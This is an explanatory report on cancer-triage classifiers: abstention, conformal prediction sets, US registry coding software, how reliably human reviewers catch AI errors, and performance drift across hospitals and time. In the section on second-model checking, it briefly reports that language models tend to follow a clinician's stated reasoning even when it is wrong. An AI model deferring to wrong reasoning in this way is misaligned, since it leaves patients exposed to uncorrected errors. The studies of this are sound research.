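Developers can also build abstention into the training. A deep abstaining classifier is a neural network with one extra output, "abstain", alongside the ordinary labels. Nobody marks any training example as one to abstain on. The network learns when to abstain from its loss function, which is the score that training tries to make as small as possible. Dhaubhadel, Mohd-Yusof and colleagues (2025), in *Global explainability of a deep abstaining classifier*, give it as

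L = (1 − p_abstain) × (−Σ t_i × log(p_i ÷ (1 − p_abstain))) + α × log(1 ÷ (1 − p_abstain))

Here p_i is the probability of label i, p_abstain is the probability of abstaining, and t_i is 1 for the right label and 0 for the others. The first term is the usual penalty for giving the right label a low probability, and it shrinks as p_abstain rises. The second term is a penalty for abstaining. It grows as p_abstain rises, and α sets its size.

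Let q be the correct label's share of the probability not assigned to "abstain". If the network doesn't abstain, the loss is −log q. Moving a little probability to "abstain" reduces the first part of the loss in proportion to −log q and increases the second part in proportion to α. Abstaining therefore lowers the loss only when −log q is greater than α, that is, when q is below e^−α.

| Penalty (α) | Abstaining lowers the loss if the right label's share is below |
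|---:|---:|
| 0.1 | 90% |
| 0.5 | 61% |
| 1 | 37% |
| 2 | 14% |

With a very small α, the network abstains on almost everything, and with a very large α it never abstains. The correct label for a new report is unknown, so the network has to rely on text features that were associated with high losses in training to decide whether to abstain.

The share of cases that the network declines can vary even when α stays the same. In an earlier study, *Why I'm not Answering*, Dhaubhadel, Mohd-Yusof and colleagues (2020) trained a network on reports from Louisiana and Kentucky. With the same α, it declined to name the cancer's site in 24% of new reports from those states and 29% of reports from Utah and New Jersey.

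That study also compared the network with an ordinary classifier of the same design. On the Louisiana and Kentucky reports where the abstaining network named a site, it was right 98.80% of the time and the ordinary classifier 98.75%. The extra output helped pick out the doubtful reports but did not make the answers more accurate.

### Returning more than one label

Conformal prediction returns a set of labels with a stated error rate. *Implementing Trust in Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer Diagnosis* (2025) describes the usual steps. The developer chooses an error rate, say 10%, and takes labelled cases that the classifier was not trained on. Each case gets a score that is high when the classifier gave the right label a low probability. A common score is one minus that probability.

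With 99 cases, the developer sorts the scores and takes the 90th smallest as the limit. Suppose it is 0.85. For each new report, the software returns every label with a score of 0.85 or less, which means a probability of at least 15%. If the classifier gives lung cancer 60%, breast cancer 25%, bowel cancer 10% and skin cancer 5%, the set is lung and breast. A service could accept sets with one label and pass the others to a person, who would know which labels were still possible.

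The guarantee assumes exchangeability, which roughly means that the new case comes from the same source as the 99 and could have been any one of them. If so, the new case's score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, 90 of which are within the limit. The right label will therefore be in the set at least 90% of the time, however poor the classifier is. A new report template or a different mix of patients can break the assumption, but the software would still display the same error rate.

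The 90% is also an average over all sets, including those that list every option. *A Leakage-Proof Benchmark and Conformal Selective Triage for Electrohysterogram-Based Preterm Birth Prediction* (2026) applied the method to recordings of electrical activity in the womb. The sets contained the right outcome close to 90% of the time, but 72.7% of them contained both possible outcomes and so could not be wrong. All the errors must have been among the other 27.3%, which gave a single answer. Those single answers were therefore right only about 63% of the time:

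(90 − 72.7) ÷ 27.3 = 0.63

A hospital that accepted every single-label set because of the "90%" would have been wrong on more than a third of them.

Sets of possible labels are more useful when there are many labels and the classifier's first choice is often nearly right. *Probing, Fusion, and Trustworthiness* (2026) tested such sets on four cancer classification tasks using several kinds of data. When the top label was wrong, the set still contained the right one 79.7% of the time. In one example, the set for a breast cancer contained "triple negative" and two other labels. Triple-negative cancer needs quite different treatment, and a doctor who saw the set would know to check for it.

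### How the American registries use abstention

MOSSAIC, a project of the National Cancer Institute (NCI) and the Department of Energy, has developed software that reads pathology reports and codes the cancer's site, subsite, histology (tissue type), laterality (side of the body) and behaviour (for example, whether it is invasive). NCI runs SEER, a group of registries that covers about 48% of the US population, and the Department of Energy provides the supercomputers. The production model is a neural network with a form of deep abstention, which lets it decline cases.

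SEER's *Screening for Reportability*, a chapter of the registries' software manual dated 1 December 2025, describes a workflow with two programs. The first decides whether a report concerns a cancer that the registry has to record. If it doesn't, the report updates the patient's follow-up information and leaves the workflow. Otherwise, the second program tries to code the report. The software accepts the codes when the program has high confidence in the report as a whole. Among these reports, accuracy is above 97% for each field and for all fields combined.

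Sometimes the program is confident about each field but not about the report as a whole. It codes some of these reports too, and staff check a random sample. The manual calls this group extremely accurate, but the 97% figure applies only to the first group. Staff code everything else. They see up to three suggestions per field, each with a score, and the manual warns that the scores only rank the suggestions and are not probabilities. Reports with certain combinations of site and histology always go to a person, however confident the program is, because registries have asked for that.

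The share of reports that the software codes by itself has grown slowly. In early 2024, NCI put it at 23–27% in 19 registries, with over 98% accuracy across all fields. NCI estimated that this saved 14,000 hours of work a year and aimed to raise the share to 50% by the end of 2024. *Path-BigBird*, a paper on a possible successor model, put the share at about 25%. In a September 2024 talk, *AI in Medicine*, Hanson reported about 32% in 22 registries, although a later slide still had the older range. The 32% appears to be the latest published figure, and there is no sign that the registries reached 50%.

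Hanson equates the 32% with about 270,000 reports, but that figure is 32% of the roughly 850,000 cancers the registries record each year. Each cancer usually generates several records, so the true number of reports could be quite different.

The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) classifies the system as neither "rights-impacting" nor "safety-impacting" in *NCI-DOE Collaboration, MOSSAIC project*, an entry in its AI inventory for 2024. FedScoop reports that only two of nearly 450 entries in HHS's most recent inventory are labeled high-risk, the category that requires heightened risk management. The system's low-risk classification is reasonable for software whose mistakes end up in cancer statistics, but it doesn't indicate how risky the same software would be if it decided which patients to see first.

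### What it took to reach 97%

SEER requires more than 97% accuracy before it will use a classifier's codes. Dhaubhadel and colleagues (2025) measured how much coverage a classifier loses to meet this requirement. They trained and tested an abstaining network on 1.04 million reports from Louisiana and Kentucky, and adjusted α for each field until accuracy was close to 97.5%.

| Field | Possible labels | Accuracy with no abstention | Accuracy on answered reports | Reports declined |
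|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Behaviour | 4 | 98.0% | 97.9% | 0.3% |
| Site | 70 | 91.8% | 97.6% | 17.5% |
| Laterality | 7 | 91.7% | 97.6% | 21.5% |
| Subsite | 325 | 68.7% | 97.5% | 72.0% |
| Histology | 599 | 78.6% | 97.5% | 78.5% |
| All five | – | 52.2% | 97.5% | 87.3% |

On histology, the ordinary network mislabeled about 214 of every 1,000 reports, while the abstaining network declined 785. If the two networks would have given much the same answers, as in the 2020 study, the ordinary network labeled roughly 580 of those 785 correctly. Staff would then spend most of their time on reports that the software could have coded correctly.

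The network also declined reports on some cancers more often than others. For lung cancer, it declined 59% of reports on small-cell carcinoma and 88% of those on adenocarcinoma, the most common type. It never used the label "non-small-cell carcinoma" for lung cancer or "mixed ductal and lobular carcinoma" for breast cancer, though it had found about 40% of each without abstention.

The network declined 94.1% of the reports on mixed breast cancers and got the other 5.9% wrong, because it never used the right label. This is slightly worse than the total abstention on rarer or more confusing classes that Dhaubhadel and colleagues describe. Overall accuracy stayed above 97% because common cancers made up nearly all the reports the network answered. An accuracy target set across all answered cases therefore doesn't protect patients with a rare cancer, and a hospital would need to see accuracy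 and coverage for each cancer type.

Some of these labels may have been impossible to get right from the text. Adenocarcinoma is a kind of non-small-cell carcinoma, and under the registries' rules, the choice between the two labels can depend on what a doctor has confirmed elsewhere or how the patient was treated. Registry staff also assign one label to each case, often from several documents, and every report on that case gets that label. A vague biopsy report can therefore have a precise label that nobody could infer from it, in which case the classifier is right to decline.

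The 2020 study had already examined which reports cause abstention by removing words at random and checking how the network's output changed. Reports that mentioned metastasis, lymph nodes or several parts of the body were the main source of difficulty when the network had to name the cancer's site. "Metastasis" or a related word appeared in 65% of the lung cancer reports that the network declined and 40% of those it classified correctly. The registries code a cancer by where it began, so a report on a tumour that has spread to the liver may contain a lot about the liver and little about the original site. Newer models may classify such reports more accurately.

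### The metastasis study, per 1,000 reports

The same project has built a classifier to find metastases, which the registries do not routinely track. In *Large-scale deep learning for metastasis detection in pathology reports*, Krawczuk, Fox and colleagues used 60,471 reports from four registries. Staff had labelled each report as showing metastasis, showing none, or undetermined. The researchers trained a small network and used a simple confidence cut-off to decide which reports it should leave unclassified. When the network classified every report, its recall was 0.894, compared with 0.824 for Llama 3, an older general-purpose model. When it classified only the 72.9% of reports on which it was most confident, its recall rose to 0.969.

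Recall here is an average over the three labels, weighted by how common each is, so it equals the share of reports labelled correctly. A recall of 0.969 therefore doesn't mean that the network found 96.9% of the metastases. The figures for 1,000 reports are as follows.

| | Network's answer right | Network's answer wrong | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Answered | 706 | 23 | 729 |
| Passed to a person | 188 | 83 | 271 |
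| Total | 894 | 106 | 1,000 |

The cut-off catches 83 of the 106 mistakes. To correct those 83, registry staff, who read and code such reports, would have to read 271 reports. If they made no mistakes themselves, 977 of the 1,000 reports would end up with the right label.

Hanson's talk gives the share of each group's reports that the network declined, which then go to staff. The totals differ slightly from those above because the published rates are averages over several test runs.

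| Label given by staff | Reports | Answered by the network | Passed to a person |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Metastasis | 247 | 128 | 119 |
| No metastasis | 716 | 588 | 128 |
| Undetermined | 37 | 11 | 26 |
| Total | 1,000 | 727 | 273 |

The network declined 48% of the reports that showed metastasis and only 18% of those that didn't. As a result, 44% of the declined reports showed metastasis, compared with 18% of the answered ones. The network's confidence was lowest for the sickest patients, probably because it was trained on fewer reports like theirs and because those reports are more complicated.

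Abstention also failed on some reports that had no clear answer. The network was trained to output only yes or no, and it gave a confident answer on about 690 reports that staff had marked as undetermined. When 66 of these were reread, 21 did not contain enough information to decide.

### When waiting is the harm

A registry can leave declined reports in a queue because the patient's treatment doesn't depend on how quickly the registry processes them. ORNL, the national laboratory that builds the models, says the project helped cut the time between a diagnosis and the processing of its pathology report from 22 months to 14. Another week for a difficult report adds little to a delay that long.

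In triage, a declined letter or report has no priority until someone assigns one. Suppose a hospital used the metastasis classifier to decide which reports a cancer team reads first. If the team started with the reports labelled "metastasis" and left the declined ones for later, nearly half of the patients with metastases would be in the slower queue. It would be better to put the declined reports near the top, because a reader would find a metastasis in more than two in five of them.

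A hospital that cut its staff to match the average rate of declined reports would build up delays whenever the reports became harder. Suppose 1,000 reports arrive every 20 working days, and the hospital keeps enough readers for 14 declined reports a day, which just covers the average rate of 27%. In Hanson's figures, the rate varied from 23% to 32% between test runs. At 32%, the classifier would decline 16 reports a day, and after 20 days the backlog would be 40 reports, or nearly three days' work.

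Using the same cut-off for both answers may be wrong for triage. The metastasis study used 0.955 for both, so the network could give a final "no metastasis" when its estimated probability of metastasis was 4.5%. A single cut-off makes sense for a registry, where either error produces one wrong code. But in England a 3% risk of cancer is enough for an urgent referral, so triage needs a much stricter cut-off for "no cancer" than for "cancer".

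Registries also get more than one chance to notice a cancer, because each case draws on an average of 3.6 records, according to NCI. This makes it safer for their first program to discard reports without anyone reading them. *In-Domain Supervised Pathology Report Classification* (Hands, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested two versions of that program on reports from Kentucky. One missed 1.0% of the reports the registry needed, and the other missed 0.3%, or about 460 of 154,580. The second version's miss rates were highest for rare cancers, such as those of the tongue, mouth and gum. Another record may well bring such a case to the registry's attention later, whereas a patient with a suspected cancer may have only one referral letter.

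Triage software needs a rule for what happens to a declined case, including a time limit for a person to read it. The safest default is to treat the case as urgent until then. Conformal prediction, which gives each letter a set of possible labels, can help to set this rule. If a developer calculates the threshold for including cancer from cancer cases alone, with an error rate of 1%, then on average no more than 1% of patients with cancer will get a set that leaves cancer out. Letters whose sets include cancer would go to a reader first. The developer would need at least 99 labelled cancer cases, and the guarantee would hold only while new cancer patients resembled them. A weak classifier would include cancer in most sets, so staff would still have to read most letters urgently.

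## Does human review catch the classifier's mistakes?

Human review can catch a classifier's mistakes only in the documents that someone reads, and readers often accept wrong answers. In a 2025 trial, doctors who received wrong advice from a language model did worse than doctors who received correct advice, even though all had been trained to judge AI output. Most research uses invented cases, and none of the studies described here tested staff reviewing a cancer triage tool's output.

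### Which mistakes can a reviewer reach?

"Human review" can mean that staff read every document, only those the classifier flagged, only those with uncertain classifications, or a random sample. Suppose a hospital receives 1,000 referral letters, 100 of them for patients with cancer, and a classifier flags 90 of those 100 and 180 of the other 900. This leaves 10 missed cancers among 730 unflagged letters. Suppose the 200 unflagged letters with the least certain classifications include six of those 10, and a reader recognises 80% of the missed cancers in the letters they read.

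| What staff read | Letters read | Missed cancers among them | Missed cancers caught, on average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Every letter | 1,000 | 10 | 8 |
| Flagged letters only | 270 | 0 | 0 |
| The 200 least certain unflagged letters | 200 | 6 | 4.8 |
| A random tenth of the unflagged letters | 73 | 1 | 0.8 |

Staff who read only flagged letters can't find the cancers the classifier missed. They can dismiss false alarms, but they may also dismiss real cancers. If they wrongly dismissed 5% of the 90 flagged cancers, the number missed would rise from 10 to 14 or 15. The hospital could prevent this by letting staff move a letter up the queue but never down, though all 180 false alarms would then stay in it.

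If the classifier made confident mistakes, as Tev1 did about bone in the mouth cancer reports, the 200 least certain letters would contain fewer than six of the missed cancers.

A random sample is a poor way to catch individual mistakes. The 73 letters would include none of the 10 missed cancers about a third of the time. Sampling is useful for measuring how often the software is wrong, and American cancer registries use it this way. *Can Human Clinical Rationales Improve the Performance and Explainability* (Metzner, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes specialists checking about 10% of the pathology reports that software had coded with enough confidence. A hospital would need a large sample to do the same for missed cancers. With one missed cancer in every 73 unflagged letters, staff would have to read about 2,200 letters to find 30.

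### How often do doctors accept a wrong answer?

The 80% in the example is probably too high. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. Roughly 70% of the doctors consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

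Doctors with error-free advice put the right diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for doctors whose advice contained errors. Those figures cover all six cases, but only three had errors in the advice. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, doctors with faulty advice were right in about 62% of the cases where it contained errors. Every doctor in the trial had access to advice, so we can't tell how much of the drop came from being misled and how much from losing a correct suggestion.

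Most randomised research on such advice has used written cases or structured tasks. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* describes a test of a model that suggested diagnoses during a simulated consultation, while the doctor was still gathering information. It too reports signs that doctors over-relied on the suggestions.

In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave 28 doctors at a Chinese hospital the real admission records of patients with rare blood diseases, some of them cancers. Each doctor made a diagnosis, saw a list of 10 possible diagnoses from ChatGPT-o1, and could then change the answer. The lists helped junior doctors and non-specialists but made no significant difference to blood specialists. When the right diagnosis was missing from the list, doctors'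 answers usually stayed the same or got worse. Only the answers that got worse are evidence of harm, because a list can hardly lead anyone to a diagnosis it doesn't contain. The study was too small to show how common such answers were.

Cases that are hard for a model also tend to be hard for people. Yu and colleagues compared seven models with doctors' admission diagnoses for 158 patients, and the models tended to do worse on the cases where the doctors did worse. A reviewer who recognises 80% of all cancers from referral letters may therefore recognise far fewer of those a classifier has missed.

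Reviewing often means approving something that software has already written. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises a 2025 study by Biro and colleagues, in which 20 primary care doctors checked 18 AI-drafted replies to patients' messages. Four drafts contained errors, and the doctors missed two-thirds of these on average. Only one doctor dealt with all four. According to Epocrates, a medical reference service, doctors sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited, yet 90% of the doctors said the drafts were trustworthy. If hospital staff read every referral letter but missed errors at the same rate, they would catch about three of the 10 missed cancers in the example.

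The clearest figures on reviewers' experience come from mammograms. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, describes Dratsch and colleagues' study of 27 radiologists. The first 10 suggestions they saw were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When a suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The suggestions came from the researchers, not a real product, so these percentages may not apply to a working clinic. But a good classifier would also build trust by being right most of the time.

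### Can a second model do the checking?

Language models can be much better than people at finding some kinds of errors. May and colleagues planted errors in simulated discharge summaries for cancer patients, such as the wrong chemotherapy or a laboratory value that contradicted the rest of the document. Targeted Oncology's *AI Models May Serve as Scalable Adjunct to Oncology Documentation Workflows* (2026) gives the results.

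| Reader | Planted errors found |
|---|---:|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.8% |
| o4-mini-high | 87.8% |
| Oncology specialists (average) | 47.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 35.6% |

Gemma, the only model in the table that a hospital could run on its own computers, found fewer errors than the specialists. Google and OpenAI have since released stronger models than the top two in the table.

A missed cancer may be harder to find than a planted error. If a summary names one drug in the treatment plan and another in the medication list, a careful reader can spot the conflict from the document alone. But if a classifier marks a vague referral letter as routine, the letter may contain nothing that contradicts that label.

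May and colleagues also warn about false positives. Suppose a second model checked the 730 unflagged letters in the example and queried nine of the 10 missed cancers and 10% of the other 720 letters. Staff would then read 81 letters, 72 of them false alarms. At the same 80% recognition rate, they would catch about seven of the missed cancers. Reading all 730 letters would catch eight, but staff would have to read about nine times as many letters.

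This calculation assumes that the second model doesn't repeat the classifier's mistakes, but it may well do so if it can see the classifier's answer. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) found that language models tended to follow a clinician's reasoning, including when it was wrong. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, by Everett, Bunning and colleagues, found something similar in a sample of 58 cases. Some doctors gave the model their own three diagnoses and then asked for its independent analysis, which included all three in 48% of those cases. When the model gave its analysis first, it included all three in only 3% of cases. A checking model should therefore receive the letter without the classifier's answer, and a model from a different developer would probably be safer than a second copy of the same one.

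### Changing what reviewers see

One remedy is to hide the software's answer until the reviewer has made a decision. Xu and colleagues tested how nearly 800 people, from members of the public to primary care doctors, used AI advice on pictures of skin conditions. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that people, including doctors, deferred to the advice more when they saw it before forming their own view.

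Everett and colleagues found a less clear result with written cases. Their 70 doctors averaged 85% if they saw the model's analysis first and 82% if they answered first, a difference that could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, those who saw the analysis first scored about nine percentage points higher. The model alone scored 87%, so deferring to it usually helped. Seeing its analysis first could still lead to worse answers when the model is wrong. But hiding the software's answer until someone has read the letter loses much of the time the software was meant to save, so a hospital might do it only for a sample of letters.

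Showing reviewers the source sentence behind a model's answer saves time and can improve accuracy. In *Cutting chart-review time and improving database accuracy in inflammatory bowel disease*, Neuse, Janssen and colleagues (2026) asked three doctors and a medical student in New York to extract details from patients' records. For half of the patients, a screen showed a model's answer next to the note it came from, with the relevant passage highlighted. Accuracy was 89% with this display and 68% without it, and the median time per patient was 3.6 minutes instead of 9.4. The model alone had scored 69% on a separate test with somewhat different details, so people and the model together were probably more accurate than either alone.

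A highlighted passage is most useful for checking something the model found. In the separate test, the model never extracted a family history of cancer, although some of the records contained one. With no highlighted passage to check, a reviewer would have had to search the notes. The highlight can also be in the wrong place, as Claude's boxes on the bowel cancer referral forms nearly always were.

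Even a genuine source can make a wrong answer more convincing. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology doctors answered exam-style questions alone and then saw a model's answer with citations. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. When a doctor had been right and the model was wrong, doctors kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases if they thought none of the citations supported the model, but in only 8 of 23 if they thought one did. The doctors judged the citations themselves, so some may have rated a citation as supportive because the answer had already persuaded them.

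The same thing could happen in triage. A classifier might mark a letter as routine and highlight the words "colonoscopy normal in 2019". The quote is accurate and looks reassuring, but it doesn't explain why the patient has started losing weight.

Longer explanations have mostly failed to protect people from wrong advice. Yu and colleagues showed their doctors the model's full reasoning after the list of diagnoses, but this did not reduce the effect of a bad list. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate and visual explanations did not remove the effect. It also cites Umerenkov and colleagues, who found that explanations made doctors more likely to agree with a diagnosis, although the explanations contained errors.

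Explanations also take time to read. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), doctors' comments suggested that the more detailed displays distracted them from the patient's case. A few doctors wrote that the AI's advice made them think harder about the case, and most of them had seen a plain recommendation.

The effect of an explanation also depends on who reads it. In Xu and colleagues' study, explanations raised the accuracy of members of the public by about 13% when the AI was right and lowered it by about 21% when the AI was wrong. Primary care doctors' accuracy stayed about the same, and medical students deferred to wrong advice more than doctors did. A practice that asks reception staff to check a triage tool shouldn't assume that explanations will help them notice the tool's mistakes.

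Metzner and colleagues tried to improve the classifier by training it on the words that registry staff had highlighted in pathology reports to justify corrected codes. Adding 96,679 of these highlights to the training data raised the better of their two models from 90.0% to 90.4% accuracy at naming where the cancer began. Adding the same number of ordinary labelled reports raised it to 90.8%. Training on highlights made the model only slightly better at picking out the words that staff had marked, and the researchers did not test whether this helped reviewers catch mistakes. They recommend spending staff time on labelling more reports if accuracy is the goal.

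There is little evidence that limiting reviewers' workload helps them catch mistakes, and it comes from images rather than clinical text. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), specialists estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples. In 38 of 560 assessments, wrong AI advice led them to abandon a correct judgement about whether the share was above 25%, while in 29, right advice led them to correct a wrong one. Time pressure didn't change how often they followed wrong advice, but it made their estimates less accurate when they did.

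Lighter workloads also don't make missed cancers more common among the letters a reader checks. In the example, a reader who checked 20 unflagged letters a day would come across a missed cancer about every four days, and might stop expecting to find any. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, people also defer more to software when its output is harder to check.

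### When review makes the result worse

Some evidence suggests that a doctor with a model can do worse than the model alone. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, randomised 50 doctors to diagnose written cases with or without GPT-4. As *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports, the median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. To improve on this result, Everett and colleagues designed a system that compares the doctor's answers with the model's and comments on the differences. Their doctors scored close to the model but not above it, and among those who answered first, answers got worse in about 8% of cases after they saw the model's analysis.

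The results from Chanda and colleagues show that human review can lower accuracy. The published counts imply that the model's answers were right in 644 of the 736 decisions (87.5%). Doctors who could accept or reject those answers were right in 608 (82.6%). They followed wrong advice in 17 of the 48 decisions where they had started with the right answer. They lost more correct answers by not taking right advice, which happened in 61 of the 171 decisions where it would have corrected them.

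These comparisons favour the model, because an exam question or a written case normally includes the facts needed to answer it. A referral letter may leave them out, in which case a doctor can phone the GP or the patient to ask. Removing the reviewer is easier to justify for tasks such as coding clear pathology reports, which registries already let software do, than for deciding that a vague letter can wait.

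At five minutes a letter, reading all 1,000 letters in the example would take about 83 hours, and reading only the flagged ones would take 22.5 hours. If flagged patients had to wait for this review, it could cause the kind of delay that triage is meant to prevent. The hospital could instead book their appointments immediately and have staff read the unflagged letters.

Checking a draft can take more work than writing from scratch. Dartmouth-led researchers analysed more than 146,000 online conversations between patients and primary care clinicians. Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies* (2026) reports that AI drafts often missed the clinical context and could give clinicians more editing to do.

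### Loss of skill

A reviewer needs to be able to do the task without the software, and relying on the software may weaken that ability. The trials described here can't show whether this happens, because they measured performance over a few cases or a single session. In these trials, experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions better than beginners, and practising doctors did better than medical students. The more experienced groups had presumably built up much of their judgement on cases that nobody had labelled for them, which suggests that a hospital relying on the software could lose some of this ability to resist wrong suggestions.

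Trainees who see only pre-sorted letters may get less of that practice. Yu and colleagues are more optimistic and suggest using models' lists of diagnoses in teaching, with a senior doctor supervising. Junior doctors in their study improved with the list in front of them, but the study doesn't show that they learned anything they could use without it. A hospital could protect the skill by having staff read some letters with the classifier's output hidden. This would also measure how well staff do unaided, which the hospital needs to know to judge whether review is helping.

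### Who is responsible for an approved mistake?

A clinician who approves a decision is normally accountable for it, even if software suggested it. That is reasonable if the clinician had the original text, enough time to read it and the authority to disagree, but less so if a hospital expects someone to approve hundreds of answers a day. In the case of the London man with a false diagnosis of diabetes, the NHS explanation focused on the staff member who saved the wrong version, although the software had invented the diagnosis and the practice relied on one person to correct it.

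Fear of blame can also push reviewers towards agreeing with the software. Doctors who accept a wrong answer can point to the tool, but if they wrongly overrule a flag, there is a record of their decision. Hospitals could reduce this pressure by recording what reviewers saw and how long they had, and by investigating wrongly accepted answers as carefully as wrongly rejected ones.

If staff read only flagged letters, no clinician has approved leaving the other 730 in the routine queue. The hospital chose the threshold and decided that nobody would read those letters, so it should be responsible for the 10 missed cancers among them. The manufacturer should share that responsibility if the classifier missed more cancers than it said the classifier would.

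## Does a classifier stay reliable at another hospital, for other patients and over time?

A classifier often performs worse at another hospital, and it can get worse at the same hospital even if nobody changes the model. Cancer registry software from Seattle was 98.6% accurate there but about 88% accurate on reports from Kentucky. Some language models also change their triage advice when only the patient's sex, income or way of writing changes. Hospitals can detect many of these problems within days if they use checks that don't depend on confirmed diagnoses, which take months.

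### What changes, and which measure moves first

Ranking, calibration and PPV can change separately, so the measure that moves first is a clue to the cause.

| What changes | What usually moves first | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer becomes rarer or more common among the patients | PPV and calibration | Patients stay in the same order, but each score now corresponds to a different risk |
| Patients have earlier disease or vaguer symptoms | Ranking | Notes about people with and without cancer look more alike |
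| Doctors use different wording or templates | Ranking, and calibration with it | Phrases the classifier relied on are missing or mean something else |
| A new staging edition or referral form comes in | Accuracy on the affected fields | The right answer may not be among the classifier's options |
| The supplier replaces a hosted model | Calibration | The new model's scores run higher or lower, so the old threshold flags a different share of patients |

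The simplest change is in prevalence. If cancer becomes half as common but the notes of patients with and without it read the same as before, PPV falls and the predicted probabilities become too high, but AUROC stays the same.

A new staging edition can cause errors that don't show up in overall performance figures. In lung cancer, for example, the ninth edition of the TNM system splits the N2 category into N2a and N2b. A classifier without these two options can't give the correct category, and its confidence may stay high.

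A hosted model can change without the hospital knowing. In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) compared two copies of Google's Gemma 3, either of which a hospital could have received when buying the model under that name. One ran on a local machine in a compressed form, and the other ran at higher precision on a provider's servers. The two copies rated patients' pain the same, but the provider's copy recommended a high opioid dose a quarter more often. The serving software and prompt format also differed, so the compression may not be the cause.

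### From Seattle to Kentucky

In November 2023, Kentucky's cancer registry began using a Seattle-trained version of the program that screens out pathology reports the registries don't need. The Kentucky staff soon had many irrelevant reports to read. Hands and colleagues trained a new version on 1.38 million Kentucky reports and tested both versions on another 418,166.

The Seattle version flagged 18.3% of the reports that the registry didn't need, compared with 9.7% for the Kentucky version, a difference of about 23,000 reports. Both versions still found at least 99% of the reports the registry needed, because their developers had tuned them to miss as few as possible. Without that tuning, the Kentucky version would have flagged only 2.1% of the unneeded reports but missed eight times as many of the needed ones.

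On the reports that staff had labelled, the gap was much wider, at 81.9% against 29.0%. Neither comparison is quite fair. Staff see only the reports that a filter has let through, so many of the Seattle version's correct rejections never reached them, which makes its false alarm rate look worse. The full test makes that rate look better, because the Seattle version had rejected about half of the reports in it and the researchers counted all of those rejections as correct.

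This test would not have shown whether the Seattle version rejected reports of real cancers. Reviewers reread 243 of the rejected reports and found none that the registry needed, so the true share of rejected reports that it needed is probably below about 1.2%. But 1% of the roughly 209,000 rejected reports would be about 2,100, more than the 1,500 or so that were counted as missed in the test.

The Kentucky version also learned the habits of its registry's staff, who label reports quickly and keep any that might matter. When reviewers reread 300 reports that staff had labelled as needed, they disagreed with 62 of the labels, and the Kentucky version had flagged 61 of those 62. Such errors give registry staff some extra reports to read. In triage, a classifier trained on a hospital's past decisions could likewise learn to put the same kinds of patients at the back of the queue as the hospital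 did.

The rejected reports also show that results can change when the model does not. When the researchers reran the Seattle version on reports it had rejected, it flagged 1.8% of them, or about 3,800. The laboratories' original messages were the same, but the software that extracts text from them had changed, partly through routine updates and partly because laboratories had altered their data format.

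There is less evidence on GPs' notes. The Dutch lung cancer model ranked patients less well at networks left out of its training. In *An Order-Sensitive Hierarchical Neural Model for Early Lung Cancer Detection*, Vagliano, Rios and colleagues (2025) describe a later Dutch model that found 93% of lung cancers about four months before the usual referral, with a PPV of 3.4%. They tested it on randomly chosen patients from the same 49 practices that supplied the training data, so the result may not hold elsewhere. They call for validation in other populations.

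Language models may cope better with change than older methods. In *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias*, Lee, Shang and colleagues (2026) found that language models were more robust than conventional machine learning to shifted or missing data in emergency triage. Even a smaller drop in performance can be too large when a tool is used to decide which patients wait.

### One cancer model over six periods

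The best-documented case of a cancer triage model being used on a new population is COLOFIT, which estimates a patient's risk of bowel cancer from their FIT result, age, sex, platelet count and average red blood cell size rather than from text. Its developers in Nottingham estimated in *COLOFIT* that using the model would require about 20% fewer investigations than the usual rule of referring anyone with a FIT result of 10 or more.

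In *External validation of the COLOFIT colorectal cancer risk prediction model*, Tamm, Shine and colleagues (2025) applied COLOFIT to 51,477 patients in Oxfordshire, 659 of whom had bowel cancer. For each of six periods, they found the risk threshold at which COLOFIT would have detected as many cancers as the usual rule, and counted the referrals at that threshold.

| Period | FIT of 10 or more | AUROC | Observed ÷ predicted cancers | Matching threshold | Change in referrals |
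|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Jan 2017 – Feb 2020 | 8.8% | 0.936 | 1.81 | 0.65% | −2% |
| Mar 2020 – Apr 2021 | 9.6% | 0.943 | 1.82 | 0.78% | −9% |
| May – Dec 2021 | 10.2% | 0.927 | 1.68 | 0.68% | −4% |
| Jan – Jun 2022 | 12.5% | 0.946 | 1.54 | 1.28% | −23% |
| Jul – Dec 2022 | 14.4% | 0.946 | 1.48 | 0.84% | −17% |
| Jan – Jun 2023 | 16.7% | 0.949 | 1.09 | 0.47% | +2% |

COLOFIT's ability to rank patients by cancer risk barely changed over six years, but its calibration was poor for most of that time. In the first period, almost twice as many people had cancer as it predicted. A hospital that checked only the AUROC would have missed this, because the AUROC doesn't measure calibration.

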